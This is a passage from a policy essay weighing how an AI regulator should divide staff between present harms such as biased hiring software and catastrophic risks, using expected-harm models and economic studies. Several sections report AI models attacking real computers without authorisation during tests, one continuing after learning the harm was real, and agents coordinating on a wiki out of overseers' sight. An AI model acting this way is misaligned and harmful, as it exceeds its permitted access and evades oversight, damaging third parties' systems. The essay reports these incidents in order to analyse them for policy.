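Xavier suggests that institutions decide in advance what evidence would trigger stricter controls, such as a new capability or a pattern of incidents. This makes sense for risks that produce warning signs before disasters, and loss of control began to produce warning signs in 2026.

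### When a projected risk starts to leave records

Until July 2026, most evidence about loss of control came from simulations and argument. Then OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic searched its own tests for similar incidents. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that Anthropic had reviewed more than 141,000 transcripts and found that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. That July review found three cases. A later search of 481 million transcripts brought the total to four, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

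These figures give very different rates. Three cases in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is about one in 120 million. Neither is the rate a regulator needs, because all four cases came from tests built by the same partner, in which Anthropic's models had instructions to hack, no working access restrictions, and none of the cyber safeguards that come with released products. The most informative comparison would be with other runs under the same conditions. We can learn very little from ordinary conversations, however many there are, about what a model does when it has a hacking task and an open connection.

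The cause was also harder to establish than the event. In July Anthropic described its three cases as closer to an operational failure, meaning that people had set up the test badly. By the end of August, according to MINT Research's *Agents and AI Security* (2026), it had identified two alignment failures, in which the model's own behaviour was at fault. Both explanations can be true, because people connected the models to the internet by accident and the models then did things they should not have done.

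An experiment supports the second part. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, so Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real and ran Claude Mythos 5 again. The model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm and still attacked. One transcript can't establish how often this would happen, but it weakens the reassuring explanation that the models attacked only because they believed they were in a simulation.

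Overall, Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned but narrow. The models kept working on their assigned exercises, sometimes tried to stop, never hid what they had done and never worked with other agents. This is somewhat reassuring about Anthropic's models, but not about OpenAI's agents, which spent two months posting thousands of messages to one another on a German wiki.

### What small incidents reveal about large ones

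The break-ins show that some advanced models will attack real computers without authorisation, at least when they have been given a hacking task. Before 2026 a sceptic could reasonably doubt that. Such attacks are one of the early steps in most accounts of how people might lose control of AI. The incidents reveal much less about the later steps, such as whether a model could copy itself widely, survive attempts to shut it down and keep people from regaining control, and nothing about whether a terrorist could make a pathogen.

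Suppose a sceptic thought there was a 5% chance that advanced models would readily attack real systems, and considers the 2026 incidents ten times as likely if that is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, the sceptic should now put the chance at about 34%. If the sceptic also thinks such behaviour has a 1% chance of ever growing into a permanent loss of control, their estimate of the overall risk rises from 0.05% to about 0.34%. For someone who puts that last chance at 50% but otherwise agrees with the sceptic, it rises from 2.5% to about 17%. The two still disagree by a factor of 50 because the incidents provide little evidence about whether such behaviour would lead to a permanent loss of control.

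In some fields, people can estimate how often large events happen from how often small ones do. Seismologists have recorded enough earthquakes to know roughly how much rarer each step up in magnitude is. Researchers don't yet know this for AI incidents. An incident a million times worse than the 2026 break-ins would be a million times rarer if every tenfold increase in damage made incidents ten times rarer, but only about 700 times rarer if each tenfold increase made them three times rarer. The handful of cases so far, all of them small, aren't enough to tell which is closer to the truth.

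Companies also change their behaviour after an incident. Anthropic can stop its partner's tests from connecting to the internet, and the number of break-ins may then fall even if the models are just as prone to attack. A year with few break-ins would be good evidence that the test environments had improved, but weaker evidence that the models had.

The public record depends heavily on what companies choose to look for and disclose. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) argues that databases built on news stories are likely to miss technical incidents in which nobody dies. The July break-ins made headlines worldwide, but a model that ignores an instruction in a company's internal system would not make the news. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that developers can collect far more detailed data on their own systems than outsiders see. Employers and software makers hold the scores needed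 to detect bias in hiring, and AI companies hold the logs needed to measure how often their models misbehave. Officials could estimate both kinds of harm much better with access to those records.

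## Can the two be weighed on one scale?

Better records would help officials judge each kind of harm, but officials would still have to decide how many staff to assign to hiring software and how many to the risk of biological weapons. Economists would compare the two by *expected harm*, which is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. On this scale, a 1% chance of losing €1 billion is as bad as a certain loss of €10 million.

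### When should one more person move?

Suppose an office has one team for observed harms and another for catastrophic risks. If moving one person from the first team to the second would prevent more expected harm than it would allow, the office should move that person. It should keep moving people until one more person would prevent the same amount of expected harm on either team, because further moves would no longer reduce the total.

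This works because of diminishing returns. A team's first investigator takes the clearest cases, and its fiftieth gets harder or smaller ones. As one team grows and the other shrinks, the gain from moving another investigator gets smaller and eventually disappears.

The total harm each problem causes plays no direct part in this. An engineered pandemic would be far worse than any amount of biased hiring, but whether the next recruit should work on pandemics also depends on how much that recruit could do about them, which is often called *tractability*. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, gives the example of asteroid impacts. If no policy could prevent the worst impacts, they are irrelevant to the choice of policy.

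Tractability can also count against work on observed harms. An official achieves less when victims would have won compensation in court anyway, or when a banned website reopens under another name the next day.

### A worked example

The AI Office's two most relevant teams had 72 people between them in July 2026. As a hypothetical example, suppose *x* of them work on observed harms and *y* on catastrophe.

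The first team prevents harm worth 10√*x* million euros a year. Four people would prevent €20 million and sixteen people €40 million, so the team has to quadruple to double its results. The second team prevents expected harm worth *b*√*y* million euros a year, where

*b* = yearly probability of catastrophe × €1 trillion loss × 0.1% reduction.

The last figure is the share of the risk that one person working alone would remove. If the probability is 1%, the expected loss is €10 billion a year. Removing 0.1% of that loss is worth €10 million, so *b* is 10.

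One more person prevents about 5/√*x* million euros of harm in the first team and *b*/(2√*y*) million in the second. Setting these equal gives √*y*/√*x* = *b*/10, and squaring both sides gives the best split:

*x* : *y* = 100 : *b*²

| Yearly probability of catastrophe | *b* | Staff on observed harms | Staff on catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | About 71 | Fewer than one |
| 1% | 10 | 36 | 36 |
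| 10% | 100 | Fewer than one | About 71 |

The answer varies so widely because it depends on the square of *b*. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the AI specialists' median probability of catastrophe was six times the superforecasters'. Two officials who disagreed that much about the yearly probability would prefer staff ratios that differ by a factor of 36.

Because *b* is a product, an equal error in the assumed reduction has the same effect. Suppose the office is right that the probability is 1%, but each of its first few inspectors would remove 0.01% of the risk rather than 0.1%. Then *b* is 1, and the office should have about 71 people on observed harms, just as if the probability had been ten times lower. People who argue about the probability of an AI disaster are therefore discussing only one of the two estimates an enforcer needs. The other, how much an inspector changes that probability,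 is probably even harder to make.

The example also assumes that a team of any size is useful. In practice, a team that evaluates models needs testers, lawyers and someone who understands biology. If a team needs a minimum size to achieve anything, the office may do better to close a small team or enlarge it than to leave it small. Suppose the minimum is 12 people. At a probability of 0.1%, the office should close the team. At 0.3%, the formula gives the team about six people, who would achieve nothing, and the office does better with 12 than with none.

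### What if the worst outcomes dominate?

The example has a single kind of catastrophe, costing €1 trillion. Suppose instead there is a 1% yearly chance of that disaster, a 0.1% chance of one ten times worse, and a 0.01% chance of one a hundred times worse. Each adds the same expected loss, €10 billion a year. The number of people the office should have on observed harms now depends on how many of these disasters the analyst counts. It should have 36 if the analyst counts only the first, 14 if the first two, and seven if all three.

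*On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman 2009) shows how serious this problem can be when losses have *fat tails*, meaning that the probability of extreme outcomes falls relatively slowly as the outcomes get worse. People's heights have thin tails, so doors don't need to fit someone four metres tall. Losses from a new kind of disaster may have fat tails because we know so little about them. Most observations fall in the middle of the range, so an analyst can learn little from them about how far the extremes reach. Even if the losses really have thin tails, an analyst who has to estimate their spread from limited data should plan as if the tails were fat.

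Weitzman combined this with the assumption that losses hurt more the poorer people already are. The amount society should sacrifice today for a little future security then grows without limit as the analyst includes worse and worse outcomes, a result he called the "dismal theorem". More data doesn't solve the problem, because any finite amount leaves the extremes uncertain.

An analyst can avoid an infinite answer by putting a value on the survival of civilisation, but then the answer depends heavily on that value. In one calculation, Weitzman assumed a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends life and valued survival at 1,000 times a year's consumption. Society should then be willing to give up about 83% of its consumption to remove the risk. With a multiple of 100, which he considered roughly right for one person's life, the same formula gives about 33%.

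Weitzman included "runaway computer systems" in a list of possible catastrophes, but his intuition in 2009 was that climate change was much more worrying. His argument applies to AI only if the losses could be almost unlimited and experience cannot rule out the worst cases. Both conditions are plausible for loss of control and much less so for most cyberattacks.

Nordhaus replied that the dismal result requires both fat tails and an extreme assumption about how people value near-total ruin. Under that assumption, society would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of its arrival were one in a number with a million digits. Real societies accept tiny risks of ruin when prevention is extremely expensive.

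He also pointed out that the theorem doesn't include policies, which matters more for staffing. If the AI Office can reduce the chance of the €1 trillion disaster but can do nothing about the two larger ones, those drop out of the calculation and the answer returns to 36. A fat tail is a good reason to look hard for ways to prevent the worst outcomes, but officials also need some reason to think their work would make those outcomes less likely.

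### What is preventing a catastrophe worth?

Governments put a monetary value on small reductions in the risk of death. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to remove a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this amount the *value of a statistical life*, and American agencies use it to decide which safety rules are worth their cost.

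In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley applied this method to disasters that would kill at least five billion people. They considered a set of American programmes against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, and expected the programmes to cost less than $400 billion over a decade. They assumed the programmes would reduce the chance of such a disaster during that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

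That would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the lowest value in the US Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth about $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then discounted the benefit at 7% a year for ten years, as if it all came at the end, which left at least $646 billion. With a reduction of 0.5 points, which they thought more likely, the benefits are over five times the cost, or over 20 times if the values for life and the discount rate are also less cautious. These estimates exclude future generations and lives outside the United States.

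The argument depends mostly on the 0.1-point reduction, and the evidence for that figure is thin. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit everything we know about ours, and claim that the programmes would prevent a disaster in at least one in 1,000 of them. They call this "a low bar", and it may well be, but on their most cautious assumptions the programmes stop being worthwhile if the true reduction is below about 0.06 points, and nobody can measure a difference that small.

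AI also makes up very little of the package. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance, while most of the money goes to preventing pandemics. The package could pass the test even if the AI part achieved nothing.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, deals with AI alone and uses the same marginal reasoning as the staffing example. Society should keep spending until another dollar would do as much good as ordinary consumption. In his model, the best ratio of safety spending to consumption is the product of three numbers:

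- how many percent the risk falls when spending rises by 1%;
- the size of the remaining risk;
- the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption.

With cautious values of 0.01, 1% and 180, the ratio is 1.8%. Jones's more detailed main calculation starts from a 1% risk of extinction within ten years. It assumes that spending could remove at most half of that risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, again without counting future generations.

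Jones did not know the true values, so he ran ten million simulations with different ones. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs, but it was zero in 33% of them. In his main calculation, it falls to zero if the risk is 0.1%, or if spending is a fifth as effective. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, reports Jones's conclusion that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". That seems reasonable for research on AI safety, on which countries spend a tiny fraction of 1% of GDP.

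Neither study settles how to divide 72 officials. Both compare preventing catastrophes with other uses of society's money, not with investigating sexual deepfakes or software used in hiring, and neither estimates what an inspector achieves. If the studies are right, the most natural conclusion is that the office should hire more people. The worked example also supports hiring. At a probability of 1%, one more person in either team would prevent about €830,000 of expected harm a year, several times the salaries in the Commission's recent job advertisements. Moving people between the teams at that probability would not reduce the total expected harm.

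### What is it worth to find out more?

An office that doesn't know the probability of catastrophe can also assign people to study it. Suppose officials think the yearly probability is either 0.1% or 10%, and consider the two equally likely. If they have to choose a split now, they should use the average, about 5%, and the office would prevent expected harm worth about €437 million a year. If they could first learn which figure is right, the average would rise to about €469 million. The office could keep nine of its 72 people permanently on the study and still prevent slightly more expected harm than it would without one, provided the study found the answer quickly.

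Information is worth this much only if it could change the decision. Learning whether the probability is 10% or 12% would be nearly useless, since the office would assign almost all its staff to catastrophic risks either way. Weitzman likewise thought researchers should spend less time refining estimates of the most likely outcomes and more time estimating how fat the tail of bad outcomes is.

Economists disagree about whether it is better to learn about a technology by using it or by waiting. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, found that society should adopt a risky technology gradually if it can learn about the dangers over time. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objected that this assumes people learn even if nobody uses the technology. If people can discover harms only by using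 the technology, faster adoption can be better, particularly if society can reverse it.

An example shows why reversibility matters. Suppose a product brings a net benefit of 1 a year if it is safe and a net loss of 1 a year if it is harmful, and there is a 60% chance that it is harmful. Trying it for a year has an expected result of −0.2. If a regulator can then withdraw a harmful product, the second year has an expected result of +0.4, because only a safe product stays on sale. The two years together come to +0.2, so the trial is worthwhile even though the product is probably harmful. If nobody can withdraw it, the second year also has an expected result of −0.2, and the regulator should have refused to allow the trial.

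An authority can order a company to stop selling its hiring software, though this does not give rejected applicants the jobs they missed. It cannot recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. Officials therefore have good reason to examine downloadable models before release, even if the chance of a disaster is small, and to rely more on complaints and audits for products they can withdraw.

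*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both ways of learning in one model. The company in the model may know more than the regulator and cares too little about harm to others. The regulator gets the best worst-case result by capping how far the company can scale up in each period and adjusting the cap as evidence arrives. A company that chooses to go slower than the cap keeps the option of stopping later if it learns something bad. The paper's result doesn't determine how high the cap should be for a real AI model, and an office without technical staff would have little basis for adjusting it.

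### Should officials assume the worst?

Many people prefer a bet with known odds to one with unknown odds, a preference economists call *ambiguity aversion*. An official who shares it might plan for the most pessimistic credible estimate of catastrophe. The precautionary principle in the Code of Practice supports a similar approach.

Precaution strongly favours work on catastrophic risks only when officials apply it to those risks alone. In the worked example, an office that took 10% as its pessimistic estimate would leave almost nobody on observed harms. But observed harms are ambiguous too, because nobody knows how many people biased hiring software has turned away. If the benefits of working on them could also be ten times larger than assumed, an office that used pessimistic figures for both would again assign 36 people to each.

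An even split also suits an office that distrusts its estimates. With the square-root formulas, it achieves at least 71% of the best possible result, whatever the value of *b*. An office that put 71 people on observed harms would achieve only about 20% of the best result if the probability turned out to be 10%, as would one that put 71 people on catastrophe if the probability turned out to be 0.1%. The even split gives up some benefit unless it happens to be the best split, but it avoids the worst mistakes. The exact percentages depend on the formulas, and officials with good evidence for one side should still use it.

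Officials also need to ask who produced an estimate. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, warn of "risk hacking", in which a company picks the method that makes its product look safest. A company that counts only recorded failures can report a probability of zero for anything that has not happened yet, and can keep its estimates low by collecting little data. Gasiola and colleagues suggest requiring estimates under several interpretations of probability.

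### Can rights have a price?

The calculations so far have put a value in euros on everything, including discrimination, and many lawyers would object to that. They would say that the hiring software wronged the woman it marked down, and that a slightly lower chance of a pandemic does not make up for it. On this view, rights limit what companies and governments may do to people, and officials should not trade violations of those rights against expected deaths.

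The AI Act supports both sides. It defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, which suggests that risk can be calculated, but the harms it covers include harm to fundamental rights. Gasiola and colleagues note that the Commission said in its 2021 assessment of the planned law that it could not quantify the effects on fundamental rights, at least not in money.

They argue that the Act nevertheless allows a kind of measurement. Courts regularly decide that one right outweighs another interest in a particular case, and over many cases these decisions reveal an order of importance. Courts sometimes also use money, as when an EU court ordered the Commission to pay a man €400 for unlawfully transferring his personal data. However, officials cannot decide how to divide staff from a ranking alone. They may agree that a death is worse than an unfair rejection without knowing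 how many unfair rejections would be as bad as one death.

Gasiola and colleagues also doubt that legislators used expected harm when they designed the tiers. Multiplying probability by severity can make an extremely severe but very unlikely harm look minor. Yet the Act bans some practices, such as live facial recognition by police in public places (with some exceptions), largely because their effects on rights are so severe. Gasiola and colleagues call this a "severity-first" approach, in which officials first ask how bad a harm would be and consider its probability only if it is bad enough.

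Using this to choose cases would not settle the dispute. Engineered pandemics and serious violations of rights would both pass the first test, and officials would still have to divide their time between them. Officials might also overlook harms that are small in each case but add up over millions of uses.

Defenders of a common scale can reply that any staffing decision already weighs observed harms against catastrophic risks. Suppose an official who checks hiring software secures fair treatment for 200 applicants a year, but could instead prevent two expected deaths a year by working on biological risks. If the office keeps the official on hiring software, it treats fair treatment for 100 applicants as worth at least as much as preventing one expected death. The consequences for the applicants and for the people who might die are the same whether or not the office does the calculation.

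Stating how many applicants an authority would forgo helping to prevent one expected death is useful even to people who cannot agree on the right number. A second authority might have an official who could either help 50 applicants or prevent five expected deaths. If the first authority moved one person from biological risks to hiring, and the second moved one person the other way, they would together help 150 more applicants and prevent three more expected deaths. They can find such improvements only if they compare what their staff achieve.

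The reply is weaker as a moral argument, because an implicit price describes what an office did without showing that it was right. Someone who takes rights seriously can accept that staff are scarce and still insist that every credible complaint of discrimination deserves a proper look, whatever the forecasts of catastrophe. But the right to life is also a fundamental right in the EU, so protecting people from a pandemic is partly a matter of rights as well as total benefits. The conflict is therefore partly between protecting people whose rights companies are violating now and protecting people whose lives a future disaster might threaten.

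Legislators have mostly not said how much weight observed harms should get relative to catastrophic risks. Levy and Perl found that none of the major AI frameworks, including the AI Act, expresses acceptable risk as a number, and they consider choosing one a value judgement for a public authority. Until an authority makes that judgement openly, managers will continue to decide the weighting whenever they assign someone to a case, and the public will have little chance to dispute it.

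## Should harms that are already happening come first?

Because the law does not say how to weigh observed harms against catastrophic risks, researchers and campaigners try to persuade officials directly. Some argue that people whom AI has already harmed should come first. Others want officials to concentrate on disasters that nobody could undo. A third group thinks both sides exaggerate the conflict, because much of the same work would help with both kinds of harm.

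### The case for people already harmed

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 2,000 people signed it, including Bengio and Elon Musk. Three days later, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that the letter addressed imaginary "powerful digital minds" and none of the harm that companies were already causing. They wrote that companies were exploiting workers and taking people's data, that synthetic media was spreading, and that a few people were gaining more and more power.

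They also argued for giving a say in AI policy to artists whose work companies had taken, workers traumatised by filtering models' outputs, and immigrants facing automated border checks. In their view, talk of superhuman machines misplaces responsibility, which lies "not with the artifacts but with their builders".

People who share this view can add that officials can check whether their work on existing harms has succeeded. If an authority orders a company to repair its hiring software, the authority can run the same pairs of CVs through the new version and see whether the women's scores have improved. But if a year passes without an engineered pandemic, officials cannot tell from that alone whether their work helped prevent one.

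Regulators who put existing harms first would still have reason to scrutinize the largest developers. Gebru and colleagues wanted companies to disclose their training data and model architectures, and the AI Office's largest batch of requests so far, which was about copyright, partly concerned training data. Their principle about builders also covers the break-in at Hugging Face. Officials can ask why OpenAI's test environment failed to contain its models without having a theory of machine minds.

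European campaigners have argued for prioritising observed harms mostly by objecting to delay. In EDRi's *Open Letter* (2026), 41 organisations and experts asked legislators to reject the AI Omnibus, which they considered a threat to the AI Act. Another open letter, published by the digital rights organisation epicenter.works, warned that national authorities could not carry out their legal duties without enough money and staff. These authorities would handle most complaints about hiring software.

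Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rank the risks similarly, but for different reasons, in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They expect AI to spread through society gradually, as earlier technologies did. If they are right, catastrophes matter far less than entrenched discrimination, job losses and concentrated power, because these harms only require people and organisations to use AI for their own ends.

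Narayanan and Kapoor call a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI "speculative", meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and more measurements then settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor think research could similarly settle whether an AI system will seize resources to pursue a badly specified goal.

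The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) proposes *resilience* as an alternative to heavy control of models, which means preparing in advance to limit the damage from a shock. It accepts that people will misuse AI and that cyberattacks could badly hurt hospitals, schools and power grids. It calls on governments to help such places find their own security flaws, and to screen orders for synthetic DNA more carefully. The AI Act gives the AI Office no power over companies that sell DNA, so on this view the office cannot provide some of the best protection against an engineered pandemic.

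However, Narayanan and Kapoor would not simply move staff to the high-risk tier, because they doubt that a whole field such as hiring deserves one risk label. Software that rejects applicants carries very different risks from software that scans their documents.

### Does a focus on proven harm keep companies in check?

It is reasonable to worry that companies will use distant threats to set the agenda, but they can also benefit when regulators must wait for proof of harm. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes how the tobacco and fossil fuel industries delayed regulation by insisting that the science was unsettled. It also documents people using the same argument about AI, for discrimination as well as catastrophes. Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford centre on technology, said there "really hasn't been massive evidence of issues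 in AI discrimination". If officials may act only on proven harm, a company that keeps its data private can also dispute whether discrimination has been proven.

A preference for results that officials can check also distorts the choice among observed harms. Casper and colleagues point out that developers can fairly easily train a model to stop making openly offensive statements about a group, while subtler prejudices remain in how the model describes the group's members. An authority that wanted clear successes would probably pursue the offensive statements, even if more people lost jobs because of the subtler prejudices.

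The events of 2026 also weaken part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case for doubting a catastrophe. They imagined a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it tried to steal them, they argued, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before trusting it with anything important. OpenAI's models failed in tests, before most of the feared disasters would have been possible, which fits this account. But OpenAI's agents also used a German wiki for two months before outside researchers exposed them, so small failures do not always lead to a prompt shutdown.

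### The case for acting before the first disaster

Casper and colleagues provide one of the main reasons for putting catastrophes first, though they do not argue for that order themselves. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and they believe this record was part of why engineers neglected safety warnings. An authority can learn from a bad hiring product and order the next developer to avoid the mistake, but anything it learns from an engineered pandemic comes too late for the people who died.

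Chloé Touzet of SaferAI adds a practical reason for the AI Office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. With about 35 enforcement staff and perhaps ten such companies, the office could assign three or four people to each. The same staff would barely make a difference if they had to inspect thousands of products.

Touzet also told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably "set the tone for years". Before the new powers began, SaferAI and others wrote to Virkkunen and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, urging them to use the powers confidently. They had reason to worry about political pressure, since Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies when the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under another law. If the office starts timidly, it may find it harder to ask later for the political backing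 it needs to confront American AI companies.

In November 2026 three organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, wrote an open letter to the European Council, where the leaders of EU countries meet. Two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, joined them. According to Uuk, they argued that systemic risk had changed drastically that year, that the latest models, above all Anthropic's Mythos, had gained dangerous hacking abilities, and that AI systems had attacked European computers after escaping human control.

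They wanted full enforcement, the means to check developers' claims, for example about computing power, and EU support for a Technology Stability Board for AI, an international body that Canada has proposed. These demands don't require the EU to take staff away from work on discrimination or deepfakes, but if leaders agreed to them without adding money, the AI Office would have to find the staff within its existing budget.

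The letter's case for urgency relies on events that have already happened. This makes it more persuasive about hacking and loss of control than forecasts alone would. But these events add little to the case about biological weapons, which are the better example of a risk where the first event could be the worst.

Touzet's point about a few companies has a weakness too. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that open-weight models, which anyone can download, are only months behind the most capable closed ones. If so, strict supervision of the leading developers only delays the spread of a dangerous capability by months. That delay is much more valuable if hospitals and software companies use it to repair their systems.

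Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government needs stronger reasons for an "extraordinary" intervention, meaning one that acts on anticipated harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible for it, or bypasses the normal democratic process. The AI Act's powers over models partly meet the first two criteria, because officials can order a developer to reduce a risk that only a third party would turn into harm. They don't meet the third, because legislators debated the powers for years. The objection applies much more strongly to a recall than to the letters the AI Office has sent so far, because requests for documents restrict companies very little.

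People also argue for putting catastrophes first because no other body is monitoring those risks. This is mostly true of advanced models in the EU, though Britain's AI Security Institute also tests them. But nobody is enforcing the Act's postponed high-risk rules on hiring software either, and discrimination law helps only if somebody notices the discrimination.

### Which harms can the courts deal with?

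Comparing inspectors with the courts is another way to decide where inspectors are most useful. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell compared two ways of making companies careful. Under liability, a company that causes harm has to pay the victims afterwards, and fear of having to pay makes it take precautions. Under regulation, officials tell the company in advance what precautions to take.

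Liability leaves the choice of precautions to companies, which usually know more than officials about their own products and so can choose better ones. Courts only have to deal with the cases where something went wrong. But liability fails when victims are unlikely to sue, or when the harm is larger than the company could pay for. A company with €10 billion has no more to lose from a €1 trillion disaster than from a €10 billion one. Kolt (2024) applies a similar argument to AI, noting that developers are under pressure to outpace competitors and are unlikely to bear the social cost of the harm they cause.

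Biased hiring software is a difficult case for the conclusion this seems to favour, that inspectors should handle catastrophic risks and courts should handle everything else. Suppose the software costs 5,000 applicants €20,000 each, and one in 50 finds out, sues and wins. Suppose also that a developer has €10 billion and its model has a 1% chance of causing a €1 trillion disaster.

| | Hiring software | Advanced model |
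|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | €100 million | €10 billion |
| Damages the company expects to pay | €2 million | €100 million |
| Cost of a precaution | €5 million | €1 billion |
| What the precaution does | Removes the bias | Halves the chance of disaster |
| Expected harm it prevents | €100 million | €5 billion |
| Damages it saves the company | €2 million | €50 million |

Both precautions are well worth their cost to society, but neither company has a financial reason to pay for its own. The maker of the hiring software expects to pay for 2% of the harm because few applicants sue, and the developer expects to pay for 1% because it would run out of money. Shavell's argument therefore supports inspection in both cases.

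The hiring case is easier to fix, though. If courts made the company pay 50 times the damage to each applicant who won in court, it would expect to pay the full €100 million. European courts rarely award anything close to that, but an authority could partly make up the difference by requiring companies to tell applicants that software had ranked them and how. If half the victims sued and won, the company would expect to pay €50 million and would have good reason to spend €5 million on a repair. Neither remedy helps with the disaster, because a bankrupt company can't pay a larger bill, and compulsory insurance helps only up to the amount an insurer can cover.

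An inspector of hiring software may therefore achieve the most by finding hidden discrimination and giving victims the evidence to sue, while an inspector of advanced models has to focus on precautions. Some cases need neither. Hugging Face, for example, knew that someone had attacked it, learned within days who was responsible, and could seek damages from a company able to pay. Courts can deal with that loss, so the AI Office can examine what a similar failure could do on a larger scale.

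Shavell's point about knowledge weakens the case for the office here, because developers know far more than officials about their own models, and an inspector might demand the wrong precaution. This is a good reason for the office to have technical staff and independent tests before officials give detailed orders.

### Work that helps with both

In 2024, Rishi Bommasani and sixteen colleagues argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* that governments should have strong evidence before committing to highly restrictive rules. They also called for more testing, monitoring and incident reporting. In 2025, a slightly larger group added in *Science* that policy should speed up the production of evidence as well as follow it.

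Casper and colleagues sharply criticised the 2024 version. They considered its milestones too vague to act on, and wrote that five of the seventeen authors had industry ties that the article did not disclose. But their own proposal has a lot in common with it. They separate *substantive* rules, which limit what a developer may do with its AI, from *process* rules, which govern how it goes about its work. They argue that ignorance can be a reason to delay a ban, but is a reason to require record-keeping sooner, because the records reduce the ignorance.

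Governments can adopt process rules without first deciding which risk matters most. If a developer documents its training data, one investigator can look for the source of a bias against women while another checks whether the data included instructions for growing pathogens. An engineer with whistleblower protection can report either problem. Casper and colleagues listed fifteen such measures and judged in February 2025 that the EU had fully adopted nine and partly adopted five. The one it lacked would let courts compare a developer's safety records with those of its competitors.

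The harms themselves are also linked. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage AI does today can make other disasters more likely or harder to handle. For instance, a government may struggle to tell people what to do in a pandemic if they no longer trust any video. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a response to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday, asks why anyone should have to choose between short-term and long-term risks.

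The answer depends partly on what the 72 people in the AI Office's compliance and safety teams are qualified to do. An employment lawyer cannot judge whether a model would help someone grow a virus, and a virologist would be little help in a discrimination case. Even if half the teams' hours went on reading documents and incident reports useful for both kinds of harm, managers would still have to divide the other half between the two.

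Sometimes the two aims also conflict. Narayanan and Kapoor endorse many "no regret" policies, such as incident reporting and whistleblower protection, but they do not think compromise will work everywhere. Open-weight models reduce the power of a few large companies, whose dominance was one of Gebru and colleagues' main concerns, but a dangerous capability cannot be recalled once the weights are released. An official deciding whether to restrict such a release cannot satisfy both sides.

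Shared evidence is also only as good as what companies provide. Bastians and Herbosch warn that the AI Act's duty to report incidents has important limits, and cite the RubyGems incident and a breach of an Australian government health portal as examples of the danger of underreporting. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that even with full access to the documents, officials often depend on a developer's own view of what "safe" means, which test is conclusive and when to stop testing. Martino Lena would make developers disclose those choices under a public classification, which would help officials compare developers, whether the test was for bias or for biological weapons.

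### Does talk of catastrophe distract people?

Much of this argument relies on what is often called the *distraction hypothesis*, the claim that talk of AI wiping out humanity draws attention away from the harm it does now. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks one version into two steps: talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, and these draw attention away from present harms. Both steps are open to doubt. ChatGPT may have caused the investment and the fear of extinction separately, and more investment in AI does not necessarily make people care less about those it harms.

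Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how these narratives affect individuals in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. The first included 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and the third 4,800 Americans in June.

In each experiment, one group read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, another read five about its immediate harms, and a third read five about its benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi started from real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times*, so that they would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how much each would matter if it happened.

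| Effect of existential-risk headlines on ratings of | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made participants somewhat more worried about what AI could do to humanity but did not reliably make them less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. In the third experiment, participants in every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

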